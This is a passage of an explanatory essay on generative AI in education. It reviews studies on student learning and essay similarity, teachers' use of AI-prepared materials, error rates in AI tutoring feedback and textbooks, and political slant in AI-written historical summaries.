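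To measure what students retain, researchers have to test them without AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, did this with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student was assigned one of three unfamiliar topics (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. Half the students, chosen at random, could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen. The other half could use the web and the library but no AI. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, 204 of the students returned to take a new test and write a new essay on the same topic, this time without AI or any other resources.

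Students with access to AI learned more. They scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, where the other group averaged 56.3%, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Both differences have an effect size of 0.27.

Contractor and Reyes also calculated each essay's average embedding similarity to the others that students in the same group wrote on the same question.

| | Average similarity without AI access | Change with AI access | Standard error |
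|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, AI allowed for half | 0.774 | +0.001 | 0.007 |
| Second essay a week later, no AI for anyone | 0.762 | −0.005 | 0.013 |

Neither change is distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the first essay runs from about −0.013 to +0.015. Essays on the same question had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for essays on the same topic but a different question. So if AI access made the first essays more alike, it was probably by less than about a fifth of that 0.07 difference. For the second essay, the upper limit is about 0.02, or somewhat under a third of the difference.

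This is surprising, since the students clearly used the model's text. A detector flagged 12.8% of the writing in the group without AI access as AI-generated, and access roughly doubled that share. Contractor and Reyes suggest as an explanation that their questions were open-ended enough to allow many good answers, unlike customer-support work, where an earlier study found that agents' replies had converged. That can't be the whole explanation, because argumentative essays are open-ended too. Inoshita and colleagues describe an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people who wrote such essays with a model tuned on human feedback produced more similar ones.

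Two features of the Middlebury experiment probably matter more. First, students mostly used ChatGPT as a tutor. Of those with access, 57% asked it to explain concepts and 31% asked it to draft text. Second, every student in both groups received the same introductory reading of about 1,300 words. The essays of students without AI were already close to it in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.746, so this shared human-written text may have caused much of the homogenization before anyone used a chatbot. The experiment is therefore good evidence about adding a model to a shared text, the usual situation in a classroom, but weaker evidence about replacing many different sources with a model.

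The similarity score could also miss a convergence of opinion. One of the carbon capture questions asked students which of three barriers (technical limits, cost or policy) was most serious. If AI had led nearly everyone to choose cost, students would still have discussed all three barriers in much the same vocabulary as before, and the score might hardly have moved. Counting how many students chose each barrier would have been cruder but better for this purpose.

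On factual questions, students with AI access probably became more alike because they were right more often. Ordinary successful teaching has the same effect. If all the questions on the first test were equally hard, the chance that two students would both answer a given question correctly was about 32% without AI access and 40% with it.

The second essay shows what students retained from using AI. Access to AI raised the share of text that the detector flagged by 12.3 percentage points in the first essay but had no effect on it in the second. A third of the AI users mainly had ChatGPT do the work for them. While they had it, their essays were clearly better than those of students without AI, but a week later that advantage was gone. In this experiment, the model's wording disappeared from students' writing within a week, though they kept much of the knowledge. Years of reading a model's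 prose might well have a more lasting effect than a single session.

### Teachers who share a tool

Those students chose how to use the AI themselves. When a teacher uses it to prepare lessons, the whole class gets the result. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft that Sungu, Lira and Duckworth released in June 2026, reports one of the first randomized trials of teachers using AI this way. The trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 middle and high school pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey for 10 weeks in spring 2025, according to Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. The researchers gave a random group of the teachers an AI assistant fitted to the national curriculum, and those teachers used it mainly for lecture notes, assignments and exams. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, adds that the trial covered fourteen schools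 and that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation, the wish to learn something for its own sake, was 0.11 standard deviations lower. The decline was larger among pupils whose teachers had used AI heavily before the trial. Average achievement did not change. But for teachers whose pupils had earned lower marks before the trial, which the researchers took as a sign of weaker teaching, achievement and confidence fell. An outside body administered the exams, so differences in how teachers grade cannot explain the drop in achievement.

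Sungu suspects that uniformity is part of the reason. He told Barshay that teachers who use generated material lose their personal voice and that "if everything is very uniform, it just becomes a bit more boring." The researchers neither observed lessons nor analyzed the materials, so they cannot say whether the materials were more uniform. Pupils could also have been bored because the materials were worse, or because their teachers were less familiar with lessons they had not written. The teachers without the assistant were free to use other AI tools, so the trial compared greater and lesser use of model-written material, and the size of the difference is unknown.

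The trial also didn't directly measure whether pupils came to think alike, since its exams tested how much they knew. But it is relevant to the weight w in the formula above, because a pupil who finds a course dull and unimportant will probably read the handouts less carefully and remember less of them. If uniform materials are boring, they would therefore do less to make beliefs uniform. Boredom would be a poor protection, though, because the pupil would also learn less of what is true.

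Sungu also conjectures that stronger teachers treat the model's output as a first draft while weaker ones hand it out unchanged. If so, any effect of shared materials on beliefs will fall mostly on the pupils of weaker teachers, and an average over all classes will understate the effect on them. The teachers themselves responded differently to the same tool. On average, they did not change their minds about whether AI helps or harms learning, but those who had used it more before the trial became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic.

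### The spread of beliefs

No study appears to have measured how much pupils' beliefs varied before and after they learned from model-written materials. The closest measurement comes from adults who talked to chatbots about politics. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals from 0 to 10. The proposals covered topics such as tax reform, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. Participants then talked with one of six leading models, three-quarters of them about the proposals and a control group about travel, and rated the proposals again.

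The ratings moved slightly apart, whereas they should have moved closer together if talking to a few similar models made people think alike. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points for the proposals on American politics and by 0.10 for those on AI. The difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so this is weak evidence that the conversations made opinions more varied, but better evidence that they did not make opinions much more alike. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican also hardly changed, rising by a statistically insignificant 0.03 points.

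Still, about 44% of people said the conversation had changed their views on at least one proposal. All six models shifted the group's average opinion in much the same way, while leaving disagreement within the group about as wide as before. The worksheet with the misleading emphasis in the oxygen example had the same pattern, but Hewitt and colleagues found that the shifts after these conversations tended to match those of people who had discussed the same proposals at length with other citizens.

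Those citizens had taken part in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people read balanced materials, discuss them in small groups and question competing experts. The organizers record participants' opinions before and after. The standard deviation of their opinions fell by 0.13 points, and the gap between the parties fell by 0.31. On this evidence, a good class discussion may make pupils think more alike than a chatbot does, even though discussion is often the first protection people mention against uniform thinking. Most teachers would welcome such agreement because the pupils would have heard the other side first.

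The chatbot result needs adjustment before it is applied to worksheets. In a conversation, people can ask about what already interests them, so two people with opposite views who talk to the same model may read quite different text, whereas a handout is the same for everyone. The participants were also adults, many of whom must have had opinions about taxes for decades, which means a low w in the formula. A twelve-year-old reading about carbon capture for the first time would probably have a higher w.

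*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) suggests that the kind of question also matters. Participants gave their view before and after reading an AI's response, in one task on factual claims and another on matters of opinion. They agreed with the AI more on the factual claims, where they also became more confident and gave more answers at the extremes of the scale. In 21% of cases, participants who had disagreed with the AI switched to its side. If a model gives a whole class the same verdict on a factual claim, pupils who move toward that verdict also move toward one another. Whether this is good for them depends on whether the verdict is true.

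## Errors in the materials and whether learners absorb them

When a model's text is accurate, people seem to remember more from it than from comparable human writing. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on this with American adults in the spring of 2024. In the first, 193 people read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Half read a blog post by labor historians at the University of Washington, and half read a summary by GPT-4o. Everyone then answered the same factual questions. The second experiment, with about 1,900 participants, replaced the blog post with shortened Wikipedia articles and added a second event, the 1968 student protests that led many American universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

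In both experiments, readers of the model's summary answered more questions correctly, scoring 0.48 standard deviations higher on average than people who read the human text. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, the average reader of the model's summary did better than about 68% of the people who read the human text. Telling readers that a model had written the summary made no significant difference.

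The first experiment favored the model because the researchers gave it the test questions and answers and told it to cover them. In the second, they fixed this by choosing questions that readers could answer from any version of the text, and the effect was just as large. They think the most likely cause is readability, since the model's sentences tended to be shorter and scored as easier to read than Wikipedia's. Good textbooks are also written to be easy to read, so a model would probably have less of an advantage over them. The researchers also tested the adults right after they read, when they would remember things they'd forget by the following week.

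The experiments measured how readily people absorb a model's text. The researchers made sure every version contained the tested facts, but they didn't test whether people would also remember false statements. Short sentences make a wrong date as easy to remember as a right one, so a summary that moved the strike to 1920 would probably have taught people that date just as efficiently, unless something made them doubt it.

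### Errors that a novice can and cannot catch

Some errors are obvious to almost anyone. A twelve-year-old who sees a map of the United States with a state called "Venecky" will not believe that the state exists. An invented fact, such as a battle that never took place, is harder to catch because it looks like any other fact, though a pupil who thinks to look it up can usually settle the matter in a minute. A fluent but wrong explanation of a concept is even harder to catch, because pupils who read it to learn the concept don't yet understand it well enough to see the error.

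Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, found examples across this whole range. In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich took a 38-exercise online mock exam. For each answer, the platform sent GPT-4 the exercise, the correct solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's response, and GPT-4 wrote the student a comment. One of the researchers, who also grades the course's real exam, read all 2,389 comments and flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a first-term student. A second researcher checked the flagged comments. They found 167 faulty comments, or 7%.

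Several of the mistakes were obvious. Ten students correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income was associated with 0.3021 euros more spending on vacations, and the model told them this was wrong because the answer was 30 cents. In an exercise about dog and cat owners, it mentioned birds and fish. It told one student that they had coordinated properly with the disability support services, which had nothing to do with the exam. Mistakes like these waste time and annoy people, and an insecure student might briefly wonder whether 0.3021 euros really is different from 30 cents, but these mistakes create few lasting false beliefs.

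Other comments contained errors that a beginner could easily miss. One exercise used a regression, a method that estimates how one quantity changes with others. One of its variables was coded 1 if a household had any children and 0 if it had none, but in 30 comments the model treated it as the number of children. Suppose the estimate for vacation spending had been −200 euros. That would mean households with children spend 200 euros less than households without. Under the model's interpretation, they would spend 200 euros less for each child, so a family with three children would spend 600 euros less. This interpretation sounds sensible, and a student who accepted it could misread other yes-or-no variables in the same way.

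Eight comments confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as school grades), with nominal ones, whose categories don't (such as eye color). Another 14 showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic while explaining a different way of calculating it. Both methods were valid and had come up in the lectures, so only the combination was wrong. Herklotz and colleagues worry most about errors in explanations of concepts, because the wording still sounds right and students are probably not used to false information in a classroom. They add that many of these explanations were incomplete for the purposes of the course rather than flatly false, and that the course instructor would have explained things differently.

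The errors also fell mostly on the students who needed help. Of the 167 faulty comments, 137 were about answers that the student had got wrong. The paper's counts imply that about 11% of the comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with 2.6% of the comments on right ones. This makes sense, since confirming a correct answer takes little explanation. The overall rate of 7% therefore understates how often struggling students saw errors and overstates how often strong students did.

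On average, each student received about 34 comments, of which 2.4 were faulty. In an end-of-term survey, 93% of those who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback rather or very useful. They may have been right, because in a course of about 300 students the realistic alternative was no individual feedback. But the rating can't show that students noticed the errors and found the feedback useful anyway.

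### How often current models are wrong

The 7% figure comes from a platform that used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and models have become far better at mathematics since. A current model would very probably recognize 0.3021 euros as 30 cents. Earlier error rates were higher. In a May 2024 study by Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari, ChatGPT's methods and answers for algebra and statistics problems were wrong about a third of the time, according to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site. The researchers' techniques for reducing errors still left an error rate of 13% in statistics.

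The drop from 33% to 13% to 7% doesn't show that errors are heading towards zero, because the two studies measured different things. The model in Munich was given the correct solution, but Pardos and Bhandari's ChatGPT was not. A teacher who asks for a new worksheet also gives the model no solutions. There seems to be no comparable public count of errors in worksheets or feedback from the models that schools are using at the end of 2026, even though many teachers use them.

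High scores on mathematics tests don't quite fill this gap, because a model can solve a problem and still give a bad hint. *Beyond Final Answers* (2025) evaluates whether models can solve algebra problems, and separately evaluates the correctness and quality of the support they give to someone working through them. Some of the Munich errors were failures of this second kind. The most common, with 34 cases, came from an exercise on quartiles, the values that divide a set of data into quarters. The model may well have been able to calculate quartiles correctly, but it kept using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one in the previous exercise.

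Better models should make mistakes like that rarer too, but the outcome also depends on what information the school's software passes to the model. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which describes an AI teaching assistant for university courses, attributes failures of logic mainly to models that don't reason step by step before answering. Besides accuracy, it aims for a system that flags when it can't solve a question or can't tell whether a solution is right, instead of giving an authoritative verdict. A model that is wrong in 1% of its comments would do much less harm if it flagged most of those comments as uncertain than if it flagged none.

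Making errors rarer will usually reduce the total harm they do, even if learners stop looking for them. Some people fear the opposite, and it is plausible that any one error would do more harm if learners were less watchful. But if 7% of comments are wrong and learners catch 15% of the errors, about 6 comments in 100 mislead someone. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time and its users trust it so much that they catch none of the errors, 1 comment in 100 does. Total harm would rise only if people who trusted the model more also relied on it for much more of their learning, which could easily happen, or if the remaining errors were the most damaging ones.

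### Two experiments with planted errors

Most technical research on hallucination, a model's plausible but false output, tries to detect or prevent it inside the system. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) points out that this research doesn't address what students do when they encounter hallucinations. Two experiments from 2025 tested this by deliberately giving learners errors, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

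In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in a Coursera-style online course. For some topics, they programmed it to make a specific factual error about what the learner was studying. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university, 177 college students and adult learners worked through practice problems, using the chatbot as much as they liked. They could check its answers against an online textbook and search engines, and they were offered a small cash bonus for reporting problems with a button under every response.

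On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly divided 252 learners into four groups, all of whom worked through twelve math problems. Three groups received feedback written by a language model, with errors in none of the messages for one group, half for another, and all for the third. The fourth group got no feedback. Learners answered the same test questions before and after the problems. Both the group whose feedback was always correct and the group whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than the group with no feedback.

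| | Li and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Introductory statistics | Math problems on three learning objectives |
| Errors | Researchers designed each one to fit the topic | Errors that a model had made |
| Where they appeared | In some of the chatbot's answers | In none, half or all of the feedback |
| Comparison | A chatbot without errors | Correct feedback, or no feedback |
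| Outcome | Accuracy on practice problems | Gain between identical tests |
| Main result | 25–30% correct with errors, 60–66% without | Wholly faulty feedback beat no feedback |

Part of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues found that a faulty tutor is worse than an accurate one, while Steinbach and colleagues found that a faulty tutor can be better than none. The second comparison may be the relevant one for a course like the one in Munich, where learners would otherwise have had no tutor. The first is the relevant one for a class that would otherwise have used a decent textbook.

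Steinbach and colleagues think learners could still learn mathematics from feedback that was always wrong because they noticed the errors. The group with wholly faulty feedback spent more time on the tasks, reported more confusion than the group with none, and rated the feedback as less accurate. They may have worked out where it went wrong. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* also mentions that a student who catches a tutor's mistake may learn to think critically, though it still describes most false feedback as undesirable.

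The more errors a learner meets, the more likely they are to notice at least one, which gives them a reason to doubt the rest of the material. Suppose a learner has a 15% chance of noticing any given error, as in Li's experiment, and that these chances are independent. A learner who meets one error will most likely miss it, but one who meets twelve has a 1 − 0.85¹², or about 86%, chance of noticing at least one. The average Munich student, with 2.4 faulty comments, would have had about a one in three chance. Real learners won't follow this formula exactly, but they will almost certainly stop trusting a tutor that is always wrong, and may well keep trusting one that is occasionally wrong.

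The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly between the tests, which fits this account. Its members may have received enough false feedback to be misled and enough correct feedback to keep trusting it. But each group had only about 63 learners, so chance could also explain why this group did worse than the groups with the most and least accurate feedback. I would not base a theory of tutoring on this result.

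The kind of error matters too. Learners can often catch an arithmetic error by redoing the sum, but they can't check a chatbot's misstatement of a statistical term that way. Li and colleagues also targeted each error at the topic the learner was studying, so anyone who believed it was likely to lose marks. A random error in a long explanation would often concern something the test didn't cover.

The outcomes differ too, and neither is ideal. Li's figures come from practice problems that people did with the chatbot at hand, so some learners may have used its answer without coming to believe it. The study was also quasi-experimental, which generally means that chance alone did not decide who met the errors, so other differences between the groups may have added to the gap. Steinbach's trial was properly randomized, but it used identical questions before and after. Repeating a question can raise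 scores by itself. The group without feedback had the same advantage, so repetition can't explain why the others gained more, though it leaves open whether they could have solved a new problem. (The abstract is no help on how useful learners found the feedback. It reports that those with wholly faulty feedback found it more useful than the other groups did, and a few lines later that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.)

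Li's experiment is probably the better guide to ordinary classroom use, because real tools make occasional, plausible mistakes in front of people who are new to the subject. Its results also allow a rough estimate of how many learners absorbed the errors, at least while they were working on the problems. If everyone who accepted an error got the problem wrong, and everyone else did as well as the group without errors, then a fall in accuracy from 60–66% to 25–30% implies that between 50 and 62% of learners accepted the error. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that novices rely heavily on what a chatbot tells them, even with a textbook open.

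Interviews and surveys suggested why. Many learners checked an answer only if it clashed with what they already knew, which works for experts but not for beginners. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds mental overload and a preference for getting the task done. The harm was uneven. Stevens News reports that people with little experience of chatbots and non-native speakers of English were less likely to report errors, and that scores fell further among women and among those who initially knew less statistics. In Steinbach's experiment, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing false feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how much anyone learned.

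Li advises keeping chatbots away from pupils' first encounter with a concept and bringing them in later, for example when a class is preparing for a test. An easier measure is to warn people. *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) describes a classroom experiment with 252 participants in which school students asked for help more often when told that the program's teaching character might make mistakes. Students who ask for more help may not catch more errors, and if the help comes from the same program, they could read more of them.

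### Errors that got past adults

Teachers can remove errors that pupils would miss, but only if they read a worksheet before handing it out. In August 2026, pupils at Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, received a planner with a map on which Kentucky was "Venecky", Louisiana was "Lookoong" and South Carolina was "Sorth Cuanto". The periodic table was distorted and the phases of the moon were unreadable. Schanie reported in *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* that parents suspected AI.

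The local television station WDRB later obtained records about the planner. According to its report *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda*, the school designed the planner itself and the district printed it for more than $3,000. Parents paid $10 a copy. A parent, Stacey Morris, found the errors after her son brought his planner home. Administrators warned teachers about a "LOT of mistakes" on pages 19 to 36 and told them to have pupils tear those pages out.

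Neither the school nor the district has confirmed that a model produced the pages. The district's statement mentions "AI tools" only in a list of sources that staff should check, and the district did not answer WDRB's question about who had designed the planner. The errors look very much like the work of an image generator, which draws lettering as part of the picture, and a person would be unlikely to type "Lookoong". WDRB, however, calls the pages only "seemingly AI-generated". The district also stressed that the pages were supplementary and had not gone through its process for approving teaching materials.

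The evidence for the complaints from Houston a month later is weaker. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find 'Misinformation' in School Classwork* (2026), a short item from a local radio station, summarizes a report about coursework in the city's school district. It describes a map with misspelled or made-up places, a story whose characters' names change partway through, and a drawing of animals that don't look quite right. The item quotes an outside education author but nobody from the district, so it doesn't confirm that the errors were as parents described them or that a model made them.

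If models did make these materials, both cases are failures of checking more than of detection. Eighteen pages of nonsense got through design and printing, though anyone who glanced at the map would have stopped it. The pupils probably came to no harm beyond a wasted $10, since the errors were too silly to believe. The changing names are a little worse for a child who is learning to read and may blame themselves for the confusion. The cases show that some schools hand out material that no one has read carefully, and such a school would miss a wrong explanation of regression far more easily than it missed Venecky.

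News reports are a poor guide to which errors are common, because they depend on a parent noticing an error and thinking it worth reporting. A garbled map makes a good photograph, so it is more likely to reach the news than a worksheet that confuses ordinal with nominal variables.

Reading everything takes teachers a lot of time. One researcher in Munich read all 2,389 comments, which at a minute each would take about 40 hours for a single mock exam, and the point of using a model was to avoid that work. In practice, the students saw their comments on request, without a teacher checking them first. A worksheet is easier to check because one reading covers the whole class, but teachers can catch only the errors they recognize. A teacher covering a subject they never studied is in much the same position as Li's learners. If Sungu is right that weaker teachers are more likely to hand out a model's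 text unchanged, materials will also be checked least where pupils most need it.

Jean Burk, the author KTRH interviewed, suggests asking the model to check its own work a second or third time. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing. A test on ordinary textbooks helps show how far such checks can be relied on.

### Mistakes in human-written books

No More Marking, an assessment company, argues that an AI tutor must be shown to be better than textbooks and older tutoring programs, which it says have error rates at or close to zero. This is plausible for the older programs, because their designers wrote the rules by hand and the programs compared each pupil's step with an expert's, but it understates the error rate of textbooks.

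Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues, in *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used language models to search two Romanian upper-secondary textbooks for mistakes. One set of models flags possible errors in each chapter, another model removes likely false alarms, and a person reviews the rest. In a 283-page computing textbook, the system flagged 56 items. An expert confirmed 35 as errors, called 13 debatable and rejected 8.

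That is at least one confirmed error for every eight pages, and the researchers did not measure how many errors the system missed. Many were slips in program code, such as a loop that would not compile. Others were as hard for a novice to catch as any error in the Munich feedback. The book defines a perfect number as one whose prime divisors add up to their product. A perfect number actually equals the sum of all its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. The book's rule would exclude 28, because its prime divisors, 2 and 7, add up to 9 but multiply to 14. In another example, a search program reports that it has found a value even when the value is absent.

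The system raised 72 flags in a 131-page history and social sciences textbook, but 49 were about grammar and only 5 were about facts. No expert checked any of the 72. The names of two Nobel laureates, Banting and Macleod, appear as "Bauting" and "Meheod", though the publisher may not be at fault. For this book, the system worked from text that software had extracted from the page files, and the researchers say this step can corrupt characters.

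Comparing these books with the Munich feedback takes some guesswork because errors were counted per page in the books and per comment in the feedback. If each page of the computing book contains ten checkable statements, about 1.2% of them are wrong. A comment on an exam answer probably contains several such statements too. On these assumptions, a 2023 model that was given the answers made errors at a rate perhaps similar to the book's or a few times higher. One Romanian textbook doesn't represent all textbooks, and publishers with larger budgets may do better. But human-written textbooks clearly contain errors too, and current models could already make them at a lower rate in routine school mathematics.

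The audit also gives some idea of how well models check teaching materials. All 18 syntax errors the system flagged were real, but only 8 of the 18 contradictions were. Its confidence was higher for correct findings than for false ones, though not by enough for a reviewer to rely on. A teacher who asks a model to check a worksheet should therefore expect help with mechanical mistakes and some false alarms about content, and cannot assume that whatever it didn't flag is correct. Teachers who accept its corrections without checking them will sometimes replace a true statement with a false one.

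Models and textbooks also differ in how their errors spread. A textbook misprint is the same in every copy, so pupils who compare notes will find that they agree. A model repeats its errors less consistently. In the quartile exercise at Munich, 34 students, almost half of those who took the exam, received the wrong explanation, so two neighbors who compared screens had a fair chance of noticing that something was wrong. A printed worksheet removes that protection within a class, because the teacher generates it once and everyone gets the same copy, but some protection remains between classes. However, a widely used model can make the same mistake in any school where someone asks a similar question, whereas a textbook's error reaches only the schools that bought the book.

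Correction can be much faster with a model. A publisher has to issue a notice or wait for the next edition, and old copies stay on the shelves. The operator of an online tool can correct it for every user in a day, sometimes with a small change. A line in the Munich answer key accepting both euros and cents would probably have prevented ten of the errors. But worksheets that teachers have already printed or saved stay uncorrected, and the operator has to learn of an error before fixing it. Li's learners reported only about one error in seven, even with a button under every answer and a cash bonus for using it.

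## Slant in materials whose facts are right

A worksheet with no factual errors still reflects its author's choices about which facts to include, how much space to give each one and how to word them. When these choices favor one side of a disputed question, the worksheet is slanted. Slant is harder to correct than an error because a reader who suspects it can't point to a false sentence.

Here are two accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, both accurate:

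> In February 1919, 65,000 Seattle workers stopped work in support of shipyard workers who wanted higher pay after wartime wage controls. Volunteers served thousands of meals a day, and the city stayed peaceful.

> In February 1919, a general strike shut down Seattle and halted its streetcars. The mayor called it an attempted revolution, and after five days the unions gave up without winning the shipyard workers a raise.

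The two accounts differ in selection, since only the first mentions the meals and only the second mentions the mayor. They also slant by emphasis, since the first opens with the workers' reasons and the second leaves them to its last few words. Finally, they slant by wording, describing the same event as "stopped work in support of" and "shut down".

Wording may matter least of the three. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a language model rewrite opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. When the model only swapped emotive words for milder ones, 179 Republican participants trusted the headlines no more than before. When it reframed the issue, conservatives in a second experiment found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and liberals did not react against the change. These results concern trust in headlines, not beliefs, but they suggest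 that a teacher who tones down the adjectives in a handout will leave most of its slant in place. Feroz and Kunst also had six models play the participants in the first experiment, and all six showed an improvement that real readers did not, so asking a model whether the edit worked won't help much.

### GPT-4o and Wikipedia on the same events

Latent slant is a slant in framing or emphasis that a model shows without being asked to. It can come from the training text, the raters who judged the model's answers, or the developer's choices. Prompted slant is a slant that someone instructed the model to adopt. A teacher who types a neutral request can get either kind, because the company that built the tool may have instructed the model to slant its answers.

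In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of both kinds of bias on 1,912 Americans, sampled to resemble the national population. Each participant read summaries of the Seattle strike and the 1968 ethnic studies protests, and was randomly assigned either shortened Wikipedia text or one of three versions written by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to write as a "historian and teacher". For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data and told it to write from that viewpoint. All the versions were factually accurate.

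After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
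| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant requested | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant requested | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The latent slant had about half the effect of the liberal slant the researchers requested. Its effect was nearly as large as that of the requested conservative slant, but in the opposite direction. The team, events and number of participants match those of the second memory experiment by Karell and colleagues, so these are probably the same readers. If so, they remembered more of the model's text and their views also moved toward its slant.

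The shift of 0.10 is small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full step, from moderate to somewhat liberal, while the other nine don't move. Shu and colleagues describe the change as one from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one. That reading is generous, since it depends on the two averages happening to fall on either side of 3.5.

The default summary's effect is also less secure than the headline result suggests. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summary had no significant effect on any group. The smaller samples are surely part of the reason. The liberal-slanted summary moved each group by 0.18 to 0.21 points, which was significant at the 5% level, but an effect half that size could easily have fallen short. However, a further statistical analysis found moderate support for there being no effect within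 the groups, which small samples don't explain as easily. A chance surplus of liberals among the people who read the default version could account for some of the overall difference.

The text with a requested liberal slant moved readers of every ideology by about the same amount. The text with a requested conservative slant significantly affected only conservatives, who moved by 0.17 points, and there was strong evidence that it had no effect on liberals. In a politically mixed class, a text like the liberal one would shift the average opinion and leave disagreement about as wide as before, while one like the conservative text would widen it. The table offers slight support for this. Dividing each difference by its effect size gives a spread of opinion of about 0.7 for the default and liberal comparisons and 0.85 for the conservative one, though these figures are imprecise because of rounding.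 The researchers suggest that the conservative instruction may have worked against the model's own lean and produced a less effective text.

Both events were left-wing protests, so the experiment can't show how summaries of a tax revolt or an anti-abortion march would affect readers. The researchers also checked summaries of a wider range of events, but didn't test their effect on readers. GPT-4o's default summaries of these events, which included anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, also tended to have a liberal framing, even when the instructions no longer mentioned a historian. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and schools now have newer models.

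The hardest problem is that the experiment has no neutral baseline, because every participant read something and Wikipedia may have a slant of its own. The experiment shows that the two texts differ in influence, but not which one distorts. If Wikipedia's article on the strike leans slightly conservative, the model's default summary might be the fairer one. If both lean liberal, the summary leans further. A fuller account of why the workers walked out might also be fairer and make readers more sympathetic.

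### What a fair account would be

Judging which texts distort requires a standard of fairness, but Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the developer Anthropic as conceding that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

The simplest standard is equal space, so if the strike's supporters get 100 words, its opponents do too. Even a teacher who knows nothing about 1919 can check this by counting, and nobody has to rule on who was right, which leaves less room for the author's own politics. But equal space misleads when the evidence is lopsided. If a passage gives the few scientists who don't attribute recent warming to human activity as much space as those who do, pupils will think the field is split. Someone also has to decide how many sides there are, and one side's 100 words can be better argued than the other's.

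Giving each view space in proportion to its support among experts fixes the climate passage. Pupils can't weigh the evidence on most questions themselves, and the balance of opinion among people who have studied a question is probably the best short guide to the truth available to them. This also works for factual questions in history, such as whether the strikers were violent, because historians can establish the answer. But expertise can't settle whether unions should be free to shut down a city, and a poll of historians on that question would mostly measure their politics. Experts are also sometimes wrong together. A strictly proportional geology textbook in 1930 would have given only a line or two to continental drift, which geologists later accepted.

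A more demanding test, known as the ideological Turing test, is whether people on each side would accept the description of their own view. It detects slant in selection, emphasis and wording at once, because people notice when someone has left out their best argument. It suits questions of value, where the other tests are weakest. Its main drawback is that the least reasonable readers can make a fair text fail. Feroz and Kunst review evidence that partisans tend to see even neutral coverage as biased against them. A second problem is that a group whose case depends on a falsehood may accept only a description that leaves the falsehood uncorrected. Asking a random sample of supporters only whether the text states their view correctly would reduce the first problem but not the second.

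For school materials, it seems best to judge factual claims by expert opinion and arguments about values by whether each side accepts how they are presented. Word counts can help identify texts that may be slanted, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a text is slanted. Applying these standards to the Seattle texts would mean having labor historians look for important omissions and asking liberals and conservatives whether each text presents their view properly. Shu and colleagues did neither. The deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used offer another standard. If a text moves readers' views in the same direction as a long, balanced discussion does, that is some reason to think it informs them.

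### Where current models lean

Developers' tests measure something slightly different from the lean of an ordinary lesson. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests that approach one topic from opposite sides. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of arguing that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare and then that it weakens it. A grading model compares the two answers and gives a lower score if one side gets three full paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points. The test also measures how often a model refuses and how well it acknowledges opposing views.

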